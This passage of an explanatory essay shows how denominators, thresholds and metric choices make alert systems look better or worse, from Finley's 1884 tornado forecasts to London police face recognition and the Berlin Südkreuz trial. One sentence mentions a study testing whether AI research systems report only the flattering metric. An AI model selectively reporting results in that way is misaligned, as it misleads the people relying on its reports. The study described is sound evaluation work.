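# How the choice of denominator and metric inflates reported AI performance

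## What goes into a performance figure?

Organisations that build, sell or run AI systems usually describe how well a system works with a single number. They might say that a face-recognition camera is 99.9% accurate, or that a language model solves 80% of a set of programming tasks. Each number is a count of successes or errors divided by a total, called the denominator. Somebody chose that denominator, as well as which people or tasks to test, what to treat as an error and how many attempts to allow. Other choices would have given different numbers for the same system, all of them arithmetically correct. Often the developer or the deployer (the organisation that puts the system into use) makes these choices, and both have an interest in a good result. Such choices have led to disputes over police face recognition, hospital alarms, gunshot detectors, software sales and self-driving cars,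 and they now affect the published scores of the most capable AI models.

The problem is much older than AI. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in eighteen districts east of the Rocky Mountains. He published success rates mostly above 95%. Two months later, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996), G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that the method contained a "serious fallacy". Finley had been right 96.6% of the time over the whole season, but a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

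### The four counts

Gilbert's point is easiest to see in a two-by-two table, with Finley's forecasts down the side and the actual weather along the top. The counts below come from *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections | 2,703 |
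| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Any system that raises alerts fits this table, whether it looks for tornadoes, wanted people or blood poisoning. The common metrics differ only in which cells go on top of the fraction and which go underneath:

- The hit rate is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 28 of 51 tornadoes, or 55%. Other fields call it recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate.
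- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the system wrongly flags, here 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 28 of 100, or 28%. Doctors know it as positive predictive value.
- The base rate is how common true cases are in the first place, here 51 of 2,803, or 1.8%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, hits and correct rejections together, here 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6%.

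Finley's 72 false alarms appear in two of these metrics, as 2.6% of the occasions without a tornado and as 72% of his tornado forecasts. Meteorologists call the first fraction the false alarm rate and the second the false alarm ratio, and the two are easily confused. The journal *Weather and Forecasting* printed a *Corrigendum* (2009) to a paper on the distinction, partly because the paper had laid out its two-by-two table the wrong way round. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, list "false positive rate" as another name for the share of alerts that are wrong, whereas most of the literature uses it for the share of non-events that trigger an alert. A reader who sees the phrase in a press release therefore has to find out which total the false alarms were divided by.

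Most modern systems do not produce a yes or no directly. They compute a score and raise an alert when it passes a threshold that somebody has set. Lowering the threshold makes the system miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, applied several thresholds to one fixed set of scores for 2,000 artificial cases, a tenth of them positive. At a high threshold, the hit rate was 78% and precision was 70%. At a low threshold, the hit rate was 95% and precision was 35%. Because the scores were the same, the difference came entirely from the choice of threshold. A hit rate and a false positive rate can therefore be paired only if both come from the same threshold.

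### Why rare targets mean wrong alerts

Suppose a camera system scans 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted by the police. Its hit rate is 80%, so it flags 8 of the 10. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 100 of the other 99,990 people. An officer therefore receives about 108 alerts, of which 8 are correct, and precision is about 7%.

The general rule takes one more step. Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false positive rate. In a crowd of N people, bN are wanted and the system catches bhN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N are not wanted and the system flags (1 − b)fN of those. Precision is hits divided by all alerts, and the size of the crowd cancels out:

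precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Now keep the system exactly as it is and make wanted people a hundred times more common.

| Per 100,000 passers-by | 10 wanted | 1,000 wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 | 800 |
| Misses | 2 | 200 |
| False alarms | about 100 | 99 |
| Precision | 7% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.70% |

The number of false alarms has barely changed, because nearly everyone in both crowds is innocent. Precision changes because the number of hits does. A developer who tests a system on a collection where one face in a hundred is wanted can truthfully report 89% precision, even though 13 in 14 of the system's alarms on the street will be wrong.

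*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) restates the same relation to show how good a system would have to be. The odds that an alert is right equal the odds before the alert multiplied by h/f, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a true case than a non-case. For the camera, h/f is 800, which is a very strong signal. But the odds that a given passer-by is wanted start at 1 to 9,999, so the odds that an alert is right are still only 8 to 100. For alerts to be right half the time, h/f would have to reach 9,999. At the same 80% hit rate, that would require a false positive rate of about one in 12,500 instead of one in 1,000.

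Hand and colleagues consider a card-fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

The base rate b is also a measurement, and if it is uncertain, so is the precision, however carefully someone has measured h and f. When OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT conversations show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, it noted in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that these conversations are so uncommon that small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers significantly.

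### Accuracy and AUC

Most people ask for accuracy, but it's close to useless for rare events. In the same notation, accuracy equals bh + (1 − b)(1 − f). When b is tiny, the first term nearly vanishes and accuracy is roughly 1 − f, so it hardly matters whether the system finds anything. The camera above is 99.90% accurate. If it were unplugged and never raised an alert, it would in effect be saying that nobody is wanted, which is 99.99% accurate. In the second column of the table, accuracy went down while precision rose from 7% to 89%.

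Baygin and colleagues illustrated Gilbert's objection with a medical-style example of 10,000 cases, 100 of them true. A rule that never raised an alert had an accuracy of 99.0%, while a screening model that found 80 of the 100 true cases had an accuracy of 94.9%. Choosing the system with the higher accuracy would therefore mean choosing the one that found no true cases. Researchers nonetheless rely heavily on accuracy. Hand and colleagues cite a survey of studies comparing classification methods in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates (one minus accuracy).

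The area under the curve, or AUC, is the usual figure in medical and machine-learning papers, and it is harder to interpret. It is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is coin-flipping and 1 is perfect ranking. The curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Because AUC always compares one case with one non-case, it doesn't depend on the base rate. Baygin and colleagues showed this by repeating every non-case in a balanced test set 99 times. AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. By Pollanen's rough conversion, alerts from a tool with an AUC of 0.70 are right about 70% of the time if half the population are true cases, about 25% at a base rate of 10%, and about 10% at a base rate of 3%.

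Statisticians disagree about whether that makes AUC misleading. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots, from which AUC is calculated, can mislead when true cases are scarce, and they prefer plots of precision against hit rate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, counter that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC), since it was only ever meant to measure ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the area under the precision-recall curve is not a general solution, because choosing models by it can favour improvements for groups in which true cases are common, at the expense of groups in which they are rare.

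The dispute is mostly about how to compare models before anyone knows where they will run, so it matters less here than it might seem. Van Calster and colleagues agree that no AUC value is high enough to label a model useful. Once a system is running, it has one threshold and one population. The people it affects want to know what happens at that threshold, but an AUC averages over many thresholds that nobody will use.

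### Choices that can flatter a system

Accuracy and AUC are only two of the places where a figure can come out better than the experience of using the system. The main choices are these:

- Which error is reported: a seller can publish the false positive rate and leave out the misses, or the reverse.
- What it is divided by: the camera's hundred wrong alerts are 0.1% of the faces scanned and 93% of the alerts raised.
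- Who is tested: the test population may be easier to get right than the people, cases or tasks that the system will meet in use.
- What counts as an error: a false alarm that nobody follows up, or that the operator files under "unconfirmed", never gets into the count.
- Which comparison is used: a self-driving car does better against the average of all human driving than against sober drivers on the same streets.
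- How many tries are allowed: a model that solves a task once in ten attempts can get full credit for it, if the score (known as pass@k) asks only for one success.
- What is left out: the published result may be the best of several runs, versions or metrics, with no word about the others, a practice that amounts to hidden selection.

The denominator is one of the subtler parts of a performance figure. Baygin and colleagues constructed a test with 10 people and 700 short recordings, and the system was right on 86% of the recordings. When each person was classified by a majority vote over their recordings, it was right for 7 of the 10 people. Three people with a great many recordings had raised the per-recording figure. If the system is meant to diagnose people, the per-person figure is the relevant one, but ten people are far too few to estimate it precisely, and its 95% confidence interval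 runs from 35% to 93%.

Leaving out results can inflate a figure just as effectively. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large public collection of data sets for testing methods, includes a small hoax. It presents an empty idea as a new algorithm that looks good on 20 data sets from the archive, then reveals that it left out others, though the results it reported "are all true". Metrics can be left out in the same way. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a study of AI systems that carry out research and write it up, tests for this by giving a system two valid metrics that disagree and checking whether it reports only the flattering one.

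These choices can also make a model look worse than ordinary users would find it. OpenAI built some of its mental-health tests around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Figures from hard cases and from ordinary traffic can both be useful, as long as the reader knows which kind they are looking at.

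### What inflation means

Inflation here means reporting a true figure that leads a reasonable reader to expect better performance than they will get in use. It need not be deliberate, and Finley seems to have been sincere. Murphy notes that Finley's paper made no specific claims about the results, and it gave the numbers of forecasts and verifications from which Gilbert could work out what was wrong.

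The definition depends on what a reasonable reader will expect, and people can disagree about that. If a police force says its system makes one false alert per thousand faces, a statistician will recognise a false positive rate and ask about the base rate, but many other readers will think that only one alert in a thousand is wrong. This common mistake is called the confusion of the inverse, and a deployer who quotes the figure alone can expect readers to make it. It therefore seems fair to call the figure inflated when it appears alone, but not when it appears beside the number of right and wrong alerts.

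Fabrication differs from inflation because the counts themselves are false. Checking whether the figures are arithmetically consistent sometimes exposes fabrication, or at least a blunder, but never inflation. Accuracy is a weighted average of the hit rate and the share of non-cases that the system correctly rejects, so it must lie between them. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a report with a hit rate of 0.90, a correct-rejection rate of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.95. No set of counts from a single test could produce all three figures.

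Training on the test is a separate problem from inflation. It happens when questions from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) end up in the data a model learns from, so that a high score may reflect memory. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), training data gathered from the web can include the benchmark's own files or blog posts that discuss the answers, and some developers add the questions deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination. Contamination can have the same effect on a reader as inflation, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats contamination, selective reporting and the choice of metric as parts of one evaluation crisis. Readers can usually correct an inflated figure using the rest of the table, but a contaminated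 test needs new questions, because dividing the old counts differently can't show how much of the score reflects memory.

### Who needs which figure

People have looked since 1884 for a metric that avoids these problems and that everyone could agree to report, but they have not found one. Within months of Finley's paper, Gilbert proposed a score that discounts hits expected by chance, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed the hit rate minus the false positive rate, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a third formula. For the same forecasts that Finley had scored at 0.966, they got 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142 respectively. Modern measures agree no better. When Hand and colleagues ranked four standard classification methods on two data sets with ten metrics, the order could change radically from one metric to the next. They advise starting from the decision to be made and picking the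 measure that fits it.

The most useful figure for the camera depends on who is making a decision. A passer-by needs the false positive rate, which is the chance of being wrongly flagged on each pass, and the number of times they will walk past. At a rate of 0.1%, a commuter who walks past twice a day, 250 days a year, will be wrongly flagged once every two years on average. An officer who has just received an alert needs the precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. The 99,890 people who walked past without being flagged are irrelevant to the officer's decision. Precision here is about 7%, which is a reason to check politely but not to make an arrest.

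Whoever pays for the system needs counts more than rates. They need to compare the number of hits with the false-alarm burden, which is the number of wrong alerts that people must handle or suffer in a given period. If checking an alert took ten minutes, 108 alerts would take 18 hours of police time and find 8 wanted people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 8 had done. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that false alarms also wear down trust, until staff begin to ignore true alerts as well. If that happens, the hit rate measured in the laboratory no longer holds in practice.

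No single level of precision is good enough for every use. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery. A commonly recommended threshold is a 10% risk, which means accepting up to nine unnecessarily extensive operations for each one that was needed, on the view that missing a cancer is nine times worse than operating too extensively. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. Pollanen looks at tools that label American defendants as high risk for violence before trial, and estimates that at a base rate of 3% about one label in nine is correct. The ratio of wrong to right is almost the same as in the surgical example, but here the people wrongly labelled may be jailed for violence they would not have committed. Pollanen recommends that courts not rest high-confidence detention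 decisions on such a label when its precision is below 20%.

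## How can one police face-recognition system look both accurate and mostly wrong?

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live facial recognition on a crowd at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. By May 2023, the Met was quoting an error rate of 1 in 6,000, or 0.017%, for the system, while Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, was quoting 85%. Both figures had a factual basis, but they used different denominators. The Met's rate was false alerts as a share of faces scanned, and Big Brother Watch's was false alerts as a share of all alerts.

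Cameras, usually on a van, film people as they walk past. Software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a comparison scores above a set threshold, officers receive an alert with both pictures and decide whether to stop the person. The software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it has not matched.

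### Per face or per alert

On 27 February 2020 the Met set up its cameras at Oxford Circus in London. They scanned about 8,600 people and raised eight alerts, of which seven were false. Business Insider reported from the Met's statistics that officers wrongly approached five people and that one alert led to an arrest.

The seven false alerts were 0.081% of the 8,600 faces but 87.5% of the eight alerts. A shopper crossing the junction had about 1 chance in 1,200 of setting off a false alert, but an officer who had just received an alert should have assumed it was wrong. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, so the hit rate for that day can't be calculated.

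Big Brother Watch used this deployment to argue that the Met's way of counting misrepresents how often matches are false. It also gave a hypothetical case in which the cameras scan 100,000 people and raise 17 alerts, all of them false. The police could still report an error rate of 0.017%, because 17 is 0.017% of the people scanned.

According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment about the Met's cameras, the 1 in 6,000 figure comes from a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, rather than from use on the street. In a study completed in March 2023, the NPL ran footage from real deployments through the software, with a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 people. When it cut the watchlist to 1,000 people, the rate fell to 1 in 60,000. The software compares every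 passer-by with everyone on the list, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times as many chances of a false match. A per-face rate therefore means little without the length of the watchlist. At Oxford Circus in 2020, false alerts were about five times as common as one would expect from the NPL's figure, although the software may have changed between then and the NPL's test.

Big Brother Watch's 85% made the system look worse than it was when the group published the figure, much as the Met's figure made it look better. The 85% covered every deployment since 2016, with 150 false matches out of 175 (the group's own table adds up to 177, which gives its exact figure of 84.7%). Of those 150, 95 came from one weekend, the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the Met was using software that it replaced that autumn. From January 2022 to May 2023, the same table lists 16 true matches and 3 false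 ones, so 16% were false. The group objects that the Met recorded some matches as true without stopping the person to check, and among 19 alerts a few such cases would make a difference. Even so, the 85% mostly described how the system had worked in 2017.

### One trial, four error rates

The best evidence on what happens after an alert comes from *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Fussey and Murray, academics at the University of Essex, observed the last six of the Met's ten trials between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat in the control rooms, watched officers deal with each alert and followed what happened on the street.

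The software raised 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers reviewed the pictures and rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost 4, usually in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one. These counts can be used to calculate at least four error rates.

| Errors counted | Divided by | Error rate |
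|---|---|---|
| 34 alerts that no check confirmed | 42 alerts | 81% |
| 14 mistaken stops | 22 stops | 64% |
| 16 alerts that officers rejected | 42 alerts | 38% |
| 34 alerts that no check confirmed | all faces scanned | 0.1%, if the cameras saw 34,000 people |

The last row depends on an assumed crowd size, but the order of magnitude is plausible, since Fussey and Murray note that the cameras normally scan many thousands of faces an hour. They describe the dispute over denominators without taking a side.

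Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported for ABC News that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, called the system "81 per cent inaccurate" in the trade magazine Police Professional. The Essex counts don't quite support this. Nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people, and Fussey and Murray warn in a footnote that eight is only the number of alerts verified as correct, so the true number may have been higher. The share of wrong alerts was between 33%, counting only the 14 proven mistakes, and 81%, if all 20 unchecked alerts were also wrong. It was probably nearer 81%, because officers could dismiss some alerts on sight, for instance when the two faces differed obviously in age or sex.

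The 64% figure is more reliable because every case in it ended with an identity check. It measures the software and the officers together, so it is the relevant figure for how often the police stopped the wrong person.

The 38% comes from a definition that evaluators of South Wales Police's trials had used, under which an alert is false if the human operator judges it to be false. This makes the officer's opinion the standard of truth, which was unreliable in London, where only 8 of the 26 alerts that officers found credible turned out to be correct. The per-alert error rate was also high in South Wales, where 2,825 of the force's 3,140 alerts (90%) were false, according to Big Brother Watch.

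### What changed after 2020

The Met's system is now much better, whichever denominator one uses. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, along with 962 arrests. The system raised 2,077 alerts in that period, so 99.5% of them were correct. The totals from the force's list of every deployment from 6 January to 16 October, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), give almost the same precision.

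| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 1 in 1,200 | 12.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | about 3.1 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 310,000 | 99.5% |
| Met, January to October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 1 in 270,000 | 99.4% |

At least three things changed. The Met moved to newer versions of the software from the Japanese company NEC. It raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024. Its watchlists also grew, from at most about 2,400 people in the trials to between about 15,000 and 19,000 in 2026. A larger watchlist increases both the number of wanted people who walk past and the number of possible lookalikes.

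Better software probably accounts for most of the drop in false alerts. The threshold was still 0.6 for most of the period from 1 January to 10 September 2024, yet Holgate and Farbey report only one false alert per 33,435 faces in that period, with 2.1% of alerts false. A longer watchlist can't explain the improvement, since by itself it would have produced more false alerts per face. The Met returned to Oxford Circus four times in the first ten months of 2026, scanned about 152,000 people and recorded 38 alerts, none of them false. At the 2020 rate, scanning that many people would have produced about 124 false alerts.

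The Met still leads with the per-face figure. Its 2025 statement gave a false alert rate of "just 0.0003%", and the "False Alert Rate" column in the 2026 list also divides by faces. At Cricklewood on 3 August, one of six alerts was false, but the column shows 0.028%. Rates this small are hard to check by eye. The list shows 0.00008% for Uxbridge on 1 October, which is a hundred times too low for one false alert among 12,308 faces.

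I would not call the recent figure inflated in the way the old one was, though. Someone who took 0.0003% to be the share of alerts that are wrong would be off by a factor of about 1,500 but would still correctly conclude that few alerts are wrong. In 2020, the same mistake would have led them to believe that an alert was almost certainly right when it was probably wrong.

Now that precision is high, other police forces have started to quote it. According to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 of its alerts were correct. With so few alerts, the true share of false ones could be as high as 5%. Critics have changed their measure too. Big Brother Watch (2025) responded to the Met's ten false alerts by pointing out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.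 That seems correct, since 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts is 46%, but it is a complaint about who is on the watchlist. The list includes sex offenders and others under court-imposed conditions, whom officers may stop to check on without a reason to arrest them.

### The same error rate with nobody caught

British Transport Police began its own pilot at London stations on 11 February 2026. It uses NEC's NeoFace M40 software, which the NPL had tested for the Met and South Wales Police, with the same threshold as the Met, 0.64. By late June, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false.

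One false alert in 330,000 faces is 0.0003%, the same rate the Met had called exceptionally low. But precision was zero, because the only alert was false. Big Brother Watch had described a very similar hypothetical case three years earlier.

A single alert is too few to estimate precision, so the zero means little on its own. The absence of true alerts is more informative. The Met's cameras produced about one true alert per 1,500 faces in 2024–25, and at that rate the railway cameras would have produced about 220. The most likely reason they produced none is the watchlist. British Transport Police said in its FAQ that the list would contain only people of interest to the force, with pictures from its own custody records. Few of those people may have walked past. It's also possible that the cameras missed them, which neither the per-face rate nor precision can rule out.

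Fixed cameras don't seem to be the problem. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts instead of a van. The cameras scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests from the pilot. The Croydon and railway pilots had almost the same rate of false alerts per face.

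Asked "How accurate is the system?", the railway force answered that, in the Met's experience, about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" had been incorrect. That figure comes from a force with a much broader watchlist, and its denominator is misstated. A reader would take a recognition to be a match, but the Met had only a couple of thousand matches a year, so the 230,000 must be faces scanned. In August the railway force extended the pilot to November and added Underground stations (Police Professional, *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground*, 2026).

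### Which figure should the police report?

The railway pilot supports the police's argument as much as the critics'. Similar software at the same threshold had a precision of 99.5% in one place and zero in another. Precision can easily vary this much because it depends heavily on the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. The per-face figure, technically called the false positive identification rate, doesn't depend on the base rate in this way. It is a recognised measure in biometrics, the NPL reports it, and it makes different sites easier to compare if their watchlists are similar in length.

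The rate of false alerts per face scanned also describes the average risk to a passer-by. At the Met's 2024–25 rate of 1 in 310,000, a commuter who passed the cameras 500 times a year would set off a false alert about once in 600 years. The risk is much higher for anyone who closely resembles a wanted person, and they face it each time they pass. On 23 February 2024, the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned him anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

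The per-face rate can't show whether a deployment found enough wanted people to be worthwhile. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality watchdog, used the watchlist as the denominator instead. Holgate and Farbey report the result for 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. On average, positive identifications equalled 0.06% of the number of people on the list, or roughly nine from a list of 15,537. This figure also reflects where wanted people were more than how well the software works, but a police force deciding where to send its officers might find it more useful than any error rate.

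National guidance asks for only some of this. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) sets out three measures for live facial recognition:

- The true recognition rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that trigger an alert. Police can measure it only by adding their own staff to a special watchlist and having them walk past.
- The false alert rate is the number of people who trigger a false alert, divided by everyone who passes. The College advises that it should be 0.1% or less in most scenarios.
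- The recognition time is the average delay between a watchlisted person passing the camera and the alert.

Precision is not among them. The 2020 Oxford Circus deployment, with a false alert rate of 0.081%, would have met the 0.1% standard even though seven of its eight alerts were wrong. Across the 4.6 million faces the Met scanned from January to October 2026, a rate of 0.1% would have meant about 4,600 false alerts instead of 17, far more than the number of true alerts. The College does note that the number of false alerts depends greatly on how many people the system scans, and it warns forces not to chase a high true recognition rate if this would leave them with more false alerts than they can manage.

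Adding precision to the list would take very little extra work, since a force has to record the outcome of each alert anyway. The Met's list of deployments already includes the necessary counts, so anyone can calculate it. I think a force should publish the counts of true and false alerts beside the per-face rate, because either precision or the per-face rate alone would have hidden something important in at least one of these deployments.

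### Who sets off the false alerts

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force's reply that this was a very small sample and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant". The force added that nobody had been arrested because of a false alert, that officers had not stopped four of the ten people, and that they had spoken to the other six for less than five minutes each.

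Ten false alerts is a small sample, but whether chance could explain why eight of them involved Black people depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. The London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* cites research finding that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with larger Black populations than average. The highest share it gives for any area is 40%, in Thornton Heath. If 40% of the people the Met scanned were Black and false alerts struck at random, the chance of eight or more out of ten involving Black people would be about 1 in 80. At 50%, it would be about 1 in 18. The Met's claim therefore looks doubtful if the comparison is with the people who walked past.

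This doesn't prove that the software is biased. A false alert requires a lookalike on the watchlist, so if Black people are overrepresented there, a Black passer-by has more possible lookalikes, even if the software works equally well on every face. The local news site South West Londoner reports that the Met attributes imbalances among its alerts to concentrating its deployments in crime hotspots. Ten cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

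According to the Met's evidence in the High Court case, the NPL's laboratory tests showed no statistically significant differences by race or gender at a threshold of 0.6. Differences did appear at lower settings. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* quotes Tony Mansfield, who presented the NPL's results to Parliament, as saying that the system "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined" at low thresholds, though he believed that the police had not used them. Fussey argues in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that the NPL report does not substantiate the Met's claims about the absence of bias. In any such test, a high threshold leaves few false matches to compare, so a real difference between groups could easily go undetected. The high threshold still protects people by making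 false alerts rarer for everyone.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court and lost in April 2026. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, said in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the judgment "shows that fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning".

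The court had considered a narrower question, whether the Met's policy of September 2024 was clear enough to satisfy human rights law. The claimants argued that it was not, because it left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras, why, and whom to look for. Holgate and Farbey disagreed, finding that the policy limits deployments to defined purposes, sets rules for watchlists and locations, and requires senior officers to give permission. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the court was not concerned with the merits of the technology as a policing tool. The claimants also did not ask it to decide whether the cameras' benefits justify the intrusion, or whether the Met had fulfilled its legal duty to consider equality.

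In the judgment's short passage on accuracy, the judges recorded evidence without testing it. Most of the figures came from a note that one of the Met's barristers drafted at the judges' request. The judges took the NPL's findings on race and gender from a Met witness's description, since neither side had referred them to the report's text. They also observed that nobody had challenged the NPL's methods. They did give false alerts both per face and as a share of alerts, which the Met's press releases generally do not.

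The ruling is therefore good evidence that the policy is lawful on the grounds argued, but it offers almost no evidence about how well the cameras work. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), a legal commentary, also emphasises how much the narrow challenge left unanswered. A later claimant could still argue that scanning millions of people is disproportionate to the results. A court hearing that case would need to know how many wanted people the cameras find, as well as how rarely they flag the wrong person.

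## What changes when a system is tested on volunteers?

Nobody can count misses in live use, so to measure a hit rate, testers have to send volunteers whose identities they know past the cameras and count how many the system recognises. These volunteers have agreed to be recognised and may not behave like people who hope to avoid it.

A well-documented trial of this kind took place at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018. Germany's Federal Police wanted to know whether live face recognition could help them find terrorists and other serious criminals. The interior ministry later summed up the result as 80% hits and one false identification per 1,000 people.

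### How the Südkreuz trial worked

Any adult who regularly used Berlin Südkreuz station could sign up for the facial recognition test there. The federal government's answer to members of parliament, *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (Bundesregierung, 2018), put the number of participants at 312 in the first six months and 201 in the second. These included eight and then seven Federal Police staff. The police spent about 12,000 euros on vouchers for participants and 965 euros on prizes. *Ein schlechtes Experiment* (Nabert, 2017) reported that each voucher was worth 25 euros and that the main prizes were for the three volunteers recorded most often.

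Each volunteer carried a transponder, a small radio tag that logged the time whenever its carrier walked through the test area. If the log showed a volunteer passing and the software raised no alert, the police could count a miss. The tags transmitted constantly, and according to DW's *Facial recognition divides German public*, the federal data protection commissioner complained that the police had not sufficiently informed the volunteers. Other travellers could avoid the test because markings on the floor and doors showed which areas had face recognition, according to the Bundesregierung's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen* (2017).

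Three competing products analysed the pictures from three of the station's cameras. In phase one, the police loaded the products with high-quality portraits of the volunteers looking straight ahead, evenly lit against a grey background. Real photos of wanted people are often much worse, so for phase two the police used two to five stills of each volunteer from the station's video. *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues, 2021) gives the hit rates from the police's final report.

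| Share of volunteers' passes recognised | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| BioSurveillance (Herta Security) | 68.5% | 82.8% |
| Morpho Video Investigator (IDEMIA) | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| AnyVision | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| At least one of the three | 84.9% | 91.2% |

Opposition members of parliament, citing the same police report, put the combined hit rate in phase one at 76.7%. The government's counts fit the higher figure better. It counted 767 misses in that phase, and if the police checked about 6,000 passes, as the members' question suggests, the hit rate was about 87%.

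Two of the products did better with the worse pictures. Ragazzi and colleagues attribute this to the software having several pictures of each person to compare. The opposition members also objected that the cameras only had to match people to pictures taken at the same station. The government replied that other stations have similar equipment, so the pictures could just as well have come from there. That reply covers the type of camera but not the angle and lighting at one particular escalator, so phase two was probably an easier test than a search with an old photo from somewhere else.

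The group of volunteers had changed too. Only four people left before the planned end of the project, according to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018), so most of the 111 missing volunteers presumably chose not to sign up for the extension. If the missing volunteers were harder to recognise than those who stayed, part of the improvement came from their absence.

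### Why combining systems also adds false alarms

In the last row of the table, a pass counts as a hit if any of the three products recognised the volunteer. Adding a product can never lower the hit rate, because no product can cancel another's match. No product can cancel another's false alarm either, so false alarms accumulate too.

Combining the three products adds false alarms faster than hits. If the products had missed people independently, their combined hit rate would have been 92% in phase one and 97% in phase two. The actual rates were lower, so several products tended to miss the same passes, presumably because the face was turned away or covered. The products also shared many of their hits but hardly any of their false alarms.

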